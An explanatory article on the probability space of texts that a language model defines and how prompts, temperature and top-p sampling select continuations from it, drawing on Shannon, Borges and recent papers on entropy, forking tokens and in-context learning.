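# The space of texts in a language model, and how a prompt selects from it

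## What space of texts does a language model define, and how large is it?

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is after a given text. Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this for contexts of thousands of words. A model that can do this after any text can also compute the probability of a whole text, word by word. It therefore assigns a probability to anything a person could type, including a recipe, a court ruling or a page of random letters. All possible texts, together with their probabilities, form the model's text space. A user's prompt is the opening of a small part of these texts, and the answer is one possible continuation.

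Thinking of a model in this way helps explain how chat assistants can often answer a request in words nobody has used before with a fitting reply that nobody has written before, which puzzles many users. An archive of finished answers could not do this, because there are far more ordinary, sensible paragraphs than people have ever written. We can calculate how many more once it is clear where the probabilities come from.

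### From the next token to a whole text

A separate program, the tokenizer, first divides the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or pieces of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses several open models, including OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI. Its vocabulary has 100,278 tokens, and on English web pages one token covers 4.79 characters on average. Tokenizers divide text differently, so a token count means little unless we know the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. According to the report, the training text comes to about 12.5 trillion tokens with this tokenizer and more than 15 trillion with any of the others it compares.

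At each position in the text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every probability is therefore above zero, and together they add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

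The system writes by sampling. It draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position. Any token can come up, though improbable ones rarely do at any given step. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the many odd tokens together hold enough probability to produce weird sentences. If they held 1% at every step, about four in ten passages of 50 tokens would contain at least one. Operators therefore often lower the temperature, a number by which the system divides all logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the word "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Always taking the top token would give the same text every time, and usually a dull one. Here, the text space means the one that the unaltered probabilities define, at a temperature of 1.

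Next-token probabilities multiply into a probability for a whole text by the chain rule:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". In the textbook example, the system draws "all" with probability 0.44 and then draws "the" after "all" with probability 0.77. The continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule is exact for any probabilities over texts, however a machine arrives at them.

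Because each factor is below one, the product shrinks as the text grows, even when every word is a natural choice. A passage of fifty tokens, each with a probability of one in eight, has a probability of about 7 × 10^−46. Such small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and count in bits. A token with a probability of one half contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in eight contributes 3 bits. The bits of successive tokens add up, so the fifty-token passage comes to 150 bits.

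Training uses the same quantity as its loss. At each position in an existing text, the training program computes the surprisal of the token that actually comes next, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave it. If the next token were "all", the loss would be 1.2 bits; if it were "that", the loss would be 3.6. The program then adjusts the numbers in the network slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. By the chain rule, the losses in a document add up to the surprisal of the whole document, so training makes real documents more probable as wholes. Because all probabilities must add up to one, the added probability has to come from other strings, nearly all of which are gibberish. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further as an assistant, which changes the probabilities again, but the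 counts here are for base models.

### Shannon's approximations to English

The scheme is much older than the computers that run it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, treated written English as a random process that emits one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols before. To give an idea of how such a process approaches the language, he made six samples from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. They begin like this:

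| What the process takes into account | Beginning of the sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing; all symbols are equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| How often each letter occurs in English | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| The letter before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| The two letters before | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| How often each word occurs in English | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
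| The word before | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon made most of these samples with an ordinary book. For the sample that takes one preceding letter into account, he opened the book at random and wrote down a letter. He then opened it at another page, read until he found that letter, wrote down the letter after it, and repeated the process with the new letter. He used the same method for pairs of letters and for whole words. He noticed that the samples resemble English over stretches about twice as long as those used to make them. He stopped at one preceding word because taking two into account would have required enormous labour.

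Besides being laborious to compile, a table of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) would be mostly empty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 possible pairs and 10^15 possible runs of three. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which had the largest training corpus of the models Scheibner and colleagues used, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Even if no run of three occurred twice in that corpus, it would contain fewer than 4% of the possible ones. The table would be even emptier for longer contexts, and the last twenty words of a new letter would almost never be in it. A neural network still computes probabilities for such contexts. The size of the space depends on probabilities existing for every context; why a finite corpus is enough to make them good is a separate problem.

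### The Library and the collection

Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel" describes a universe that consists of every possible book of a certain format. *The Artifice of Babel*, an essay on the story, calculates the number of books. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with 80 characters per line drawn from a set of 25. That makes 1,312,000 characters per book and 25^1,312,000 books, or roughly 10^1,834,097. About 10^84 books would fill the known universe. The Library contains an error-free copy of *Hamlet* and a copy for every imaginable combination of misprints, but nearly every other book is nonsense throughout.

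Borges's librarians cannot find anything because all books in the Library count equally. If a reader has the first page of a book and wants to know how the second begins, the first page doesn't help, because each of the 25 characters follows it in exactly the same number of books. Four hundred pages wouldn't help either. Identifying one particular book takes about 6.1 million bits, which is all the information the book can hold. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whom the essay quotes, extended this reasoning by rewriting the Library in Morse code and shortening the volumes until only two were left, one with a dot in it and one with a dash. Anyone can spell out every truth with those two, but they would still have to know which marks to put down.

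In *Borges and AI*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2023) imagine a collection of every text that a person could read and at least superficially understand, whether or not anyone has written it. They then imagine a paper tape with a few opening words on it. An apparatus randomly picks one of the places in the collection where those words occur, prints the word that follows there, and repeats the process with the longer tape. They call this a perfect language model. Adding a symbol that works like the "send" button of a messaging program turns the tape into a conversation. Every word on the tape, whether a person or the machine put it there, narrows the set of texts that still fit.

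This is Shannon's procedure with an infinite collection of texts in place of a book. In a real book, a run of ten words usually occurs only once, so the procedure would find that place and copy the text that follows. In a collection of all plausible texts, the same ten words occur in endlessly many places and continue in many ways.

The thought experiment doesn't specify how likely each text is to be picked. The texts cannot all be equally likely, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. A real model assigns the probabilities through the softmax and the chain rule. It gives every string some probability, even gibberish, so the collection has no sharp border. The Library and the collection of plausible texts therefore differ less in which strings they contain than in how probable those strings are. If we drop the Library's fixed book format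 and put nearly all of the probability on the tiny share of strings that read like something a person might write, the result is close to what Bottou and Schölkopf describe. An opening page does help in this space, because some continuations are now far more probable than others.

The weights measure how plausible a string is as text, not whether it is true. A false answer in the right tone can easily have a higher probability than a true one in clumsy wording. Bottou and Schölkopf write that neither truth nor intention matters for the paper-tape apparatus, only what the story so far requires. Their later essay, *The Fiction Machine* (2025), describes language models as machines that write internally consistent stories, which may or may not match the facts.

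### Possible, typical and already written

Only a small share of possible strings reads like text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible strings of 50 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

Counting the sensible ones takes Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy H, which is the average cost of the next symbol in bits:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

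The p's are the probabilities of the possible symbols. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among eight things has 3 bits. Shannon used entropy to estimate the number of likely messages of N symbols. If the symbols are independent and N is large, nearly all of the probability belongs to messages that contain each symbol about as often as its probability suggests. Multiplying the probabilities of the symbols in any such message gives about 2^(−HN), so there must be about 2^(HN) of these typical messages. Shannon proved that this estimate also holds when symbols depend on the ones before. For long messages, it hardly matters to the estimate whether the typical set holds 90% or 99% of the probability.

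Slightly uneven probabilities are enough to make typical messages a small fraction of all possible messages. One of Shannon's toy languages has five letters with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is 2.12 bits per letter, compared with 2.32 if all five were equally likely. Over 100 letters, this difference of 0.2 bits per letter adds up to 20 bits, so only about one in a million of the possible messages is typical.

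In English, some passages are far more probable than others. At an assumed entropy of 3 bits per token, a passage of 50 tokens has 150 bits of entropy, so about 2^150 passages, or 1.4 × 10^45, are typical. This is a tiny fraction of the 10^250 possible passages. A training corpus of 30 trillion tokens contains at most 3 × 10^13 passages of 50 tokens, since at most one can begin at each token. If every one were typical and none occurred twice, the corpus would contain about 2 in every 10^32 typical passages.

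The figure of 3 bits per token was an assumption, which a measured value can replace. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. His 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, arrived at a redundancy of roughly 75%, which for 27 symbols leaves about 1.2 bits per character. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, gives 1.3 bits per character as the established figure for contexts of roughly 100 characters. A passage of 50 tokens, at 4.79 characters each, is about 240 characters long, so this figure suits it because a context of 100 characters ends not far from the middle. At 1.3 bits per character, each token carries about 6.2 bits, twice the assumed value, and the number of typical passages rises to about 5 × 10^93. The 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's training corpus cover many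 languages, but even if all of them were English, they would contain no more than 7 in every 10^81 of these passages.

The next word is easier to predict late in a long document. Scheibner and colleagues had four language models play Shannon's guessing game on tens of thousands of web texts. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within the bounds Shannon had found with people. The uncertainty per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, where the measurements stop. One explanation they consider is that a long text gradually reveals a hidden common theme. The uncertainty that remains once the theme is clear would then have to be under half a bit per character, or at most 2.4 bits per token. The assumed 3 bits per token (0.63 bits per character) therefore fit a passage late in a long document better than an opening paragraph.

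| Entropy per token | Basis | Typical passages of 50 tokens | Largest share that a corpus can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | Round assumption | 1.4 × 10^45 | 2 in 10^32 (30 trillion tokens) |
| 6.2 bits | 1.3 bits per character, after about 100 characters | 5 × 10^93 | 7 in 10^81 (36 trillion tokens) |
| 2.4 bits | Half a bit per character, deep in a long text | 1 × 10^36 | 3 in 10^23 (36 trillion tokens) |

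The typical counts in the table span more than fifty orders of magnitude and are only rough estimates. Shannon's theorem applies to very long messages from a source whose statistics stay the same throughout, while fifty tokens are few and English is a mixture of poems, patents and football reports. Scheibner and colleagues found that poetry was clearly harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia. The figures also measure human texts, whereas this section is about the model's own probability distribution. The two measures agreed closely at long contexts for three of the four models, but Qwen3's own uncertainty was systematically smaller, which would lower its count. Even with these caveats, an archive of finished answers remains implausible. A corpus a thousand times larger would reduce each exponent in the last column by only three, and the smallest is 23.

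An average entropy also doesn't show how unevenly the choices are spread across a passage. In the measurements, the model could predict more tokens with near certainty as the context grew, presumably including the second half of a name the text had already used. Many other tokens in the same passage remained hard to predict. The 10^45 passages come from a moderate number of points where the text could continue in several ways, separated by stretches where the preceding text leaves almost no choice.

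Some prompts are not new to the model, although the table might suggest otherwise. The table's calculation treats a passage as a draw from all of English, but people often ask for the same things. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the most common use of language models at present is personal advice and support, and requests for help after a quarrel with a sister share many phrases. Prompts are also often short. Typical strings outnumber the 36 trillion positions in the corpus only from a length of about 7 tokens at 6.2 bits per token, 15 tokens at 3 bits and 19 tokens at 2.4 bits. "What is the capital of France?" is short enough for exact copies to be plentiful.

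The size of the space is a count of strings, including those that differ only in wording. Changing "big" to "large" in a passage makes a new string with the same content, and ten such choices between two words yield 1,024 strings that a reader would call one text. The count proves that a corpus can contain no more than a trace of the texts a model may have to handle. Researchers have to measure how far a given prompt or answer is from anything in the corpus on the texts themselves.

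### In what sense the space is infinite

Without a limit on length, the space has infinitely many members, because one can always add another token. The probabilities can still add up to one. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (Yang, 2017) gives an example with strings of the letter a, where a string of n letters has probability 0.7^(n−1) × 0.3. Every length is possible and the probabilities sum to exactly one, with less than a thousandth of the total on strings of more than 20 letters. A language model's vocabulary similarly includes a token that marks the end of the text. This token has some probability at every step, and sampling stops when it comes up. Linguists dispute whether English has infinitely many sentences, as Yang notes, but the model's space does not depend on the answer.

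Real models also have a context window, the largest number of tokens they can take into account at once. It is 4,096 tokens for OLMo 2 1B and 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. A book from Borges's Library, at 4.79 characters per token, would be more than twice as long as the larger window. The number of strings that fit into a window is finite, but far too large for anyone to list them all. For OLMo 2 1B there are about 10^20,485 strings of full length, and a window of 128,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^640,000. If a system drops the oldest tokens and keeps writing, the length again has no limit, but each new token depends only on the text still in the window.

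No string that fits in the context window has a probability of zero, because e raised to any power is positive. The space therefore includes Shannon's page of random letters and a copy of *Hamlet* with a misprint in every line. Some sampling methods do rule out strings by discarding the least probable tokens before each draw, but they do this after the network has assigned its probabilities.

A passage that is possible in this sense may still never be sampled in practice. A machine that had sampled a billion passages a second since the beginning of the universe would have drawn about 4 × 10^26. It would almost certainly not have produced any particular passage with a probability of 10^−45, which is roughly the probability of an ordinary paragraph at 3 bits per token. Sampling regularly produces ordinary paragraphs only because there are so many of them. The rest of the 10^250 strings never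 turn up in practice, because each is far less probable and even their combined probability is small.

### Text space and latent space

The space of texts is different from a model's latent space, a term that often comes up in discussions of AI. The latent space is the space of number vectors that the network computes on the way from a prompt to the probabilities of the next token. OLMo 2 1B, for example, has 16 layers. Each layer represents every input token as a list of 2,048 numbers, which it computes from the previous layer's lists. The network then uses the final layer's lists to compute the logits, which determine the probabilities.

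A point in text space is a readable string of tokens with a probability, while a point in latent space is a list of numbers. Between any two points in latent space there are always more, and nearly all of them correspond to no text. Distance also differs between the two spaces. "The treaty is in force" and "The treaty is not in force" are one word apart as strings but lead to very different next sentences, and how close their vectors are depends on the network and the layer. The claim that a prompt selects part of the text space is about continuations and their probabilities, so anyone who can sample from the model can check it without looking at vectors.

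## How does a prompt select part of that space?

A prompt fixes how the text begins. Of all the strings in the text space, only those that start with the prompt remain possible. Together they hold a small share of the total probability, and this share becomes the new whole. Recomputing the probabilities on this basis is conditioning:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

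The denominator is the combined probability of all texts that begin with the prompt. For example, suppose a model writes only short office notes. Only four possible notes begin with "The meeting is on", and their combined probability is 0.20, so this prompt has a probability of 0.20.

| Continuation | Probability together with the prompt | Probability given the prompt | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
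| Friday morning | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friday afternoon | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Monday morning | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Monday afternoon | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Dividing by 0.20 multiplies every probability by five, so "Friday morning" is still ten times as likely as "Monday afternoon". Conditioning on a prompt removes the texts that don't begin with it and keeps the others in the same proportions.

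In practice nobody has to carry out the division. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole text is a product of factors, one for each token in the prompt and the continuation. Dividing by P(prompt) cancels the prompt's factors and leaves the next-token probabilities after the prompt, which the network computes anyway. The probabilities of the continuations therefore add up to one however improbable the prompt is, whether it is a long and unusual request or "The meeting is on". In a chat, the prompt in this sense is everything in the context window, including the operator's instructions and the earlier messages.

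### What a region is

A region is the smallest set of continuations that together hold at least a chosen share of the probability, say 90%, given the prompt. In the example, the first two continuations hold 80% and the first three hold 95%, so the 90% region consists of the first three. At a threshold of 80% the region would have two members, and at 99% all four. The choice of threshold is a convention, and "Monday afternoon", which lies outside the 90% region, still appears in one of every twenty notes that begin this way.

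The members of a region also have unequal weights, which entropy takes into account. The entropy of the four continuations is about 1.65 bits. Since 2^1.65 is about 3.1, the outcome is about as uncertain as a fair choice among three notes.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) applies the same conversion to each token of an answer. Its branching factor is the effective number of choices for the next token, averaged over the answer. For the base model Llama 3 70B, answering science and technology questions at common sampling settings, the branching factor was 1.31. Over 100 tokens, that multiplies to 1.31^100, or about 5 × 10^11 different strings, so the region is very large but still a tiny fraction of the space.

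A more detailed prompt usually selects a smaller region, but not always. The next word after "The capital of France is" leaves little room for doubt, but adding "In my novel," to the start makes it less certain. Yang and colleagues found that adding information to a prompt sometimes raised the branching factor. They suspect that instructions about what to avoid, such as a ban on certain words, are partly responsible.

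### Walking down a branching tree

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the continuations as a tree. Each point in the tree is a text so far, and its branches are the possible next tokens. The prompt is one of these points, and everything the model may write after it forms the subtree below. To write an answer, the system moves down from that point, sampling one branch at a time.

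After drawing each word, the system conditions again on the longer text. In the office notes, the first word is "Friday" with probability 0.8 and "Monday" with probability 0.2. If the system draws "Monday", both Friday notes are ruled out, and the probability of "Monday morning" rises from 15% to 75%. The entropy over the notes falls from 1.65 bits to 0.81.

Every token reduces the number of texts still possible, but an unlikely token can increase the uncertainty about the rest of the text. Suppose nine notes in ten say that a meeting is cancelled, and the tenth names one of a hundred equally likely rooms. The entropy is 1.1 bits at the start, but it rises to 6.6 bits once the opening words show that the note will name a room. Yang and colleagues observed both effects in real models. The branching factor mostly fell as an answer grew longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters.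 When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again.

Text branches more at some points than at others. Reynolds and McDonell, who built a writing tool on OpenAI's GPT-3, report that the model often gave more than 99% of the probability to a single next token, and that forcing a branch there produced incoherent text. Their tool could therefore sample different tokens at each point until their combined probability reached a set threshold. This produced many branches where the probability was spread over many tokens and hardly any elsewhere.

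They also distinguish two reasons why branches differ. The same situation can lead to different events, and the prompt can leave the situation itself open. If a story hasn't revealed whether the hero's mentor is good or evil, some continuations will make him good and others evil. These continuations all fit the prompt, even though they contradict each other. For the same reason, someone who asks an assistant the same underspecified question twice can get two incompatible answers.

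### How much a single token can decide

Many of the draws change only the wording. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change the outcome, which they call forking tokens. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reason to an answer, always taking the most probable token. Then they went back to each position in this response and tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. After each alternative, the model wrote 30 new continuations, and a second model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by their probabilities to find how likely each outcome still was at that position. Analysing one response took about a million tokens.

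They repeated this for about 30 questions in each of seven tasks and used statistical tests to look for positions where the distribution of final answers changes abruptly.

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% |
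| AQuA | Solve maths problems with multiple-choice answers | 30% |
| GSM8K | Solve maths problems with free answers | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story that leads to one of two given endings | 7% |
| CoinFlip | Work out a yes-or-no question about a coin | 0% |

Each task had so few questions that a difference of ten points means little, but abrupt changes were clearly common in some tasks and rare in others.

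In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start of the response, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, and after that nearly all continuations ended with her. The most probable next token led away from the most probable answer, which can happen because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that reach it.

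Some forks were at tokens that seem unimportant. In one maths problem, the most likely answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on an opening bracket, and both were wrong. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a similar case with the small model Llama 3.2 3B. After "There are 4 friends", the most likely next token was a comma, and the calculation that followed left out the host of the birthday party. When the researchers weakened the network's general preference for frequent tokens, "invited" replaced the comma and the calculation included the host. They present this as an illustration and did not test whether the token itself caused the change.

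A position where the next token is uncertain isn't necessarily a fork. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), the model's uncertainty between "company" and "company's" is high, but the answer doesn't depend on the choice. To identify a fork, researchers have to continue the text from each alternative and compare the results.

This comparison needs many samples. With 30 continuations, the estimate for an answer whose true share is 50% is typically off by about 9 percentage points by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 200 continuations per alternative for 100 exam questions, and 1,000 for two of the questions, using two 8-billion-parameter models, one of them a reasoning model. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with long stretches in which the likely answers hardly changed and a few sharp breaks. Most of the jitter in smaller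 samples was noise, so the models were less sensitive to each individual token than the first results had suggested, though the real forks remained. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and fairly short responses, and nobody knows yet how far it holds for larger models or for long, open-ended texts.

Language models seem to plan at least some of what they write. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues suggest that models may decide as they go, while people usually plan what they say, but two findings make this doubtful as a general rule for models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering the internal activations of 23 models to favour an answer that begins with a consonant made all of them write "a" more often and "an" less often, before the noun had appeared. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations before it had written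 any reasoning, could predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model would go on to use an external tool.

The mathematics of conditioning allows both. The probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with "an", so a model can get it right only if its computation reflects which nouns are likely to follow. Some outcomes are nearly certain before the first token is drawn. In other cases, such as the actress question, the region still contains several answers until one draw removes all but one.

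### Temperature and top-p as a second selection

The prompt determines the model's probabilities, but the system's operator decides how to draw from them. Most systems change the probabilities before each draw, which amounts to a second selection after the prompt's.

Lowering the temperature is one way to do this. A temperature of τ has the same effect as raising every next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities and then rescaling. In the office notes, the probability that the first word is "Friday" rises from 80% to 94%, and the probability of "Monday" falls from 20% to 6%, but both remain possible.

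Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens altogether. At each position, the system keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales those of the kept tokens to add up to 1. After "So long and thanks for", the four possible words had probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. With p set to 0.9, the system keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities add up to 0.92, and removes "that". The three remaining probabilities become 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens, whatever their total probability.

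These settings can matter a great deal for a base model. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on science and technology questions. It answered 54% correctly with a temperature of 0.6 and p at 0.9, but only 37% with the unaltered probabilities. Accuracy fell less for the version trained as an assistant.

### Cutting tokens and cutting whole texts

Top-p applies the rule that defines a region to one token at a time, which gives a different set of texts. In the office notes, the 90% region leaves out "Monday afternoon", but top-p with p at 0.9 keeps every text. "Friday" has only 80% of the probability, so top-p also keeps "Monday". After "Monday", "morning" has only 75%, so top-p also keeps "afternoon".

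Top-p can also remove the most probable text. Suppose 90% of the notes continue with "Friday" and one of ten equally likely times, while the other 10% all say "Monday at noon". Each Friday note has a probability of 9%, so "Monday at noon" is the most probable note. But top-p applies to one word at a time, and "Friday" has a 90% probability as the first word, so a 90% cutoff removes "Monday". The same cutoff applied to whole notes would keep "Monday at noon" and nine of the Friday notes.

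The small cuts at each step compound in longer texts, so sampling with p = 0.9 does not keep 90% of the probability over whole texts. If the system discards 10% of the probability at each of fifty steps, the remaining texts originally held only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the total. The loss is smaller in practice because at many positions a single token holds nearly all the probability.

Rescaling at every step also changes the proportions among the surviving texts. A text gains probability at each position where the system cuts tokens, and these positions differ between texts. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) use a toy model to show that this can reverse which of two texts is more probable. They also tested an alternative that removes the same tokens but rescales only once, over all surviving texts, which preserves the model's original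 proportions. Adding up the probabilities of all texts is infeasible, so they approximated this method by generating many candidates and randomly accepting or rejecting them, with probabilities chosen to approximate those proportions.

The version that is faithful to the model usually produced worse text than the ordinary method. With p at 0.9 and the largest model tested (Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters), the ordinary method scored 0.51 on a measure of similarity to human writing, compared with 0.11 for the alternative. Gareev and colleagues explain this partly by length, since every additional token lowers a text's probability and a single rescaling therefore favours short texts. Repetitive text is also very probable under these models, and rescaling at every step happens to work against it. They tested only small models, and only without a real prompt.

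Temperature has the same complication. Squaring each next-token probability is different from squaring the probabilities of complete texts. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this briefly. Both methods start with P(text)^α, where α is 1/τ. Sharpening complete texts divides this by the same constant for every text, while temperature divides it by a product of normalizing constants, one for each position, each of which depends on the text before it. The two methods agree only if this product is the same for every text.

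Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, illustrate the difference with texts of two letters. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities are 44% for "ab" and 28% each for "ba" and "bb". The most likely text is therefore "ab", although a text is more likely to start with b (56%). A temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of starting with a from 44% to 39%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts and rescaling them raises it to 56%, because "ba" and "bb" are each less likely than "ab" and squaring shrinks smaller probabilities proportionally more.

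Karan and Du proposed a way to sample approximately from such sharpened texts and reported large gains in reasoning for base models. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute the explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that this method and two later ones do not reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one of the later methods, 64 parallel candidates shared only six distinct beginnings. Keeping the most probable partial texts produced most of the gains. Temperature and top-p remain the practical choice because they need only the next-token probabilities, which the network has already computed.

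### The prompt as a search query

A prompt that selects texts from a space seems similar to a search query. *The Infinite Index* (Deckers, Fröbe and colleagues, 2023) develops this comparison for image generators such as Stable Diffusion and argues that it works in principle for all kinds of documents. A traditional search index links words to stored documents so that a search engine can find them. In this comparison, the generative model takes the place of the index and produces a new document in response to the query.

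The comparison with search fits the user's experience well. People rarely find the best wording on the first try. In search-engine research cited by Deckers and colleagues, more than half of searchers reformulated at least one query, and people revise prompts in much the same way. Adding a detail usually excludes unwanted results, and changing the wording even once can produce a different set of results.

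Comparing a prompt to a search query is misleading about where the results come from. A search engine returns documents that existed before the query, and readers can often look up who wrote them and when. A language model generates a new text by sampling, so the same prompt can produce a different text each time, and there is usually no original to check. Models sometimes reproduce a training text word for word, but even then they generate it token by token.

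A search engine can also return no results, which is evidence that its collection lacks something. Deckers and colleagues point out that a generative model returns a result for every conceivable prompt. This follows from the conditioning formula, since the probabilities of the continuations add up to one after any prompt. If someone asks for a summary of a novel that doesn't exist, the model may well reply that it doesn't know the book, but the possible continuations also include fluent summaries of an invented plot. A fluent answer is therefore no evidence that the book exists.

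Many chat assistants can also search the web. When they do, a real search engine fetches documents, and the system adds them to the context window. The documents become part of the prompt, and the language model continues from the longer text.

A prompt is the first part of the text that the model continues, so its spelling, tone and layout can affect the probabilities of everything that follows. A search query, by contrast, describes the document that the user wants, and a traditional index mostly ignores the query's tone and layout.

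## What does the model take from the prompt?

The conditioning formula gives the probability of every continuation, but it doesn't explain what about a prompt makes some continuations likely. There are two accounts of this. In the evidence account, a prompt is a clue to the kind of text it belongs to, and the model predicts what texts of that kind usually contain. In the position account, a prompt determines a list of numbers, like coordinates on a map, and the continuation depends on the prompt only through these numbers. Both accounts can be true of the same model, since the first describes what a prompt reveals and the second describes how much of the prompt matters for the rest of the text, and in what form.

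### The prompt as evidence

Training text comes from many sources, such as cookbooks, novels, court records and forum posts. A prompt rarely names its source, but some sources produce its wording more often than others. The probability of a continuation is then a weighted average over the sources:

P(continuation | prompt) = sum over all sources of P(source | prompt) × P(continuation | source, prompt)

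This is the mixture formula. Its first factor is the probability that the text comes from a given source, and its second is the probability of the continuation given that source. The first factor comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, which multiplies the source's prior probability (its share of all texts) by its likelihood (how often that source produces the prompt) and rescales the results to add up to one.

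Suppose 70% of all texts are about cooking and 30% are crime stories, and a text begins with "The knife was".

| | Cookery | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of "The knife was" | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| Probability after "The knife was" | 44% | 56% |
| Likelihood of "sharp enough for the onions" as the next words | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
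| Probability after all eight words | 94% | 6% |

After the first three words, a crime text is slightly more probable than a cookery text, even though cookery texts are more common overall. The mixture formula then gives the phrase about the onions a probability of 0.44 × 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.0005, or about 0.0047. Dividing the probability of all eight words by the probability of the first three gives the same number, because the formula is the conditional probability split up by kind of text.

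Clues combine by multiplication. The phrase about the onions is 20 times as likely in a cookery text, so it multiplies the odds of cookery by 20. Many weak clues can together outweigh a strong one. Fifty words that are each 1.2 times as likely under one source multiply its odds by about 9,000. This is why tone, spelling and layout can affect an answer. Questions are misspelt more often on forums than in textbooks, so a misspelling shifts some probability towards the kind of answer found on a forum.

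The words the model writes are also evidence. If the model draws "still wet with blood" after "The knife was", a cooking text becomes very unlikely, and the next words will mostly fit a crime story. So a text whose opening fits both kinds rarely alternates between them later.

Continuing a text requires details from the prompt as well as knowledge of the source. If the prompt mentions an Inspector Marsh, the continuation should use that name, which can't be inferred from general facts about crime stories. The second factor in the formula therefore depends on both the prompt and the source.

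Training only lowers the average surprisal of the next token, and it doesn't give the model a list of sources. But if the training texts come from a mixture of sources, the predictor with the lowest possible average surprisal has probabilities that match the formula. The evidence account is a claim about these probabilities, so it can be correct even if no part of the network corresponds to "cookery".

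### Learning a task from examples

The first mathematical version of the idea was an explanation of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt while the numbers in the network stay the same. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to explain this as Bayesian inference. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

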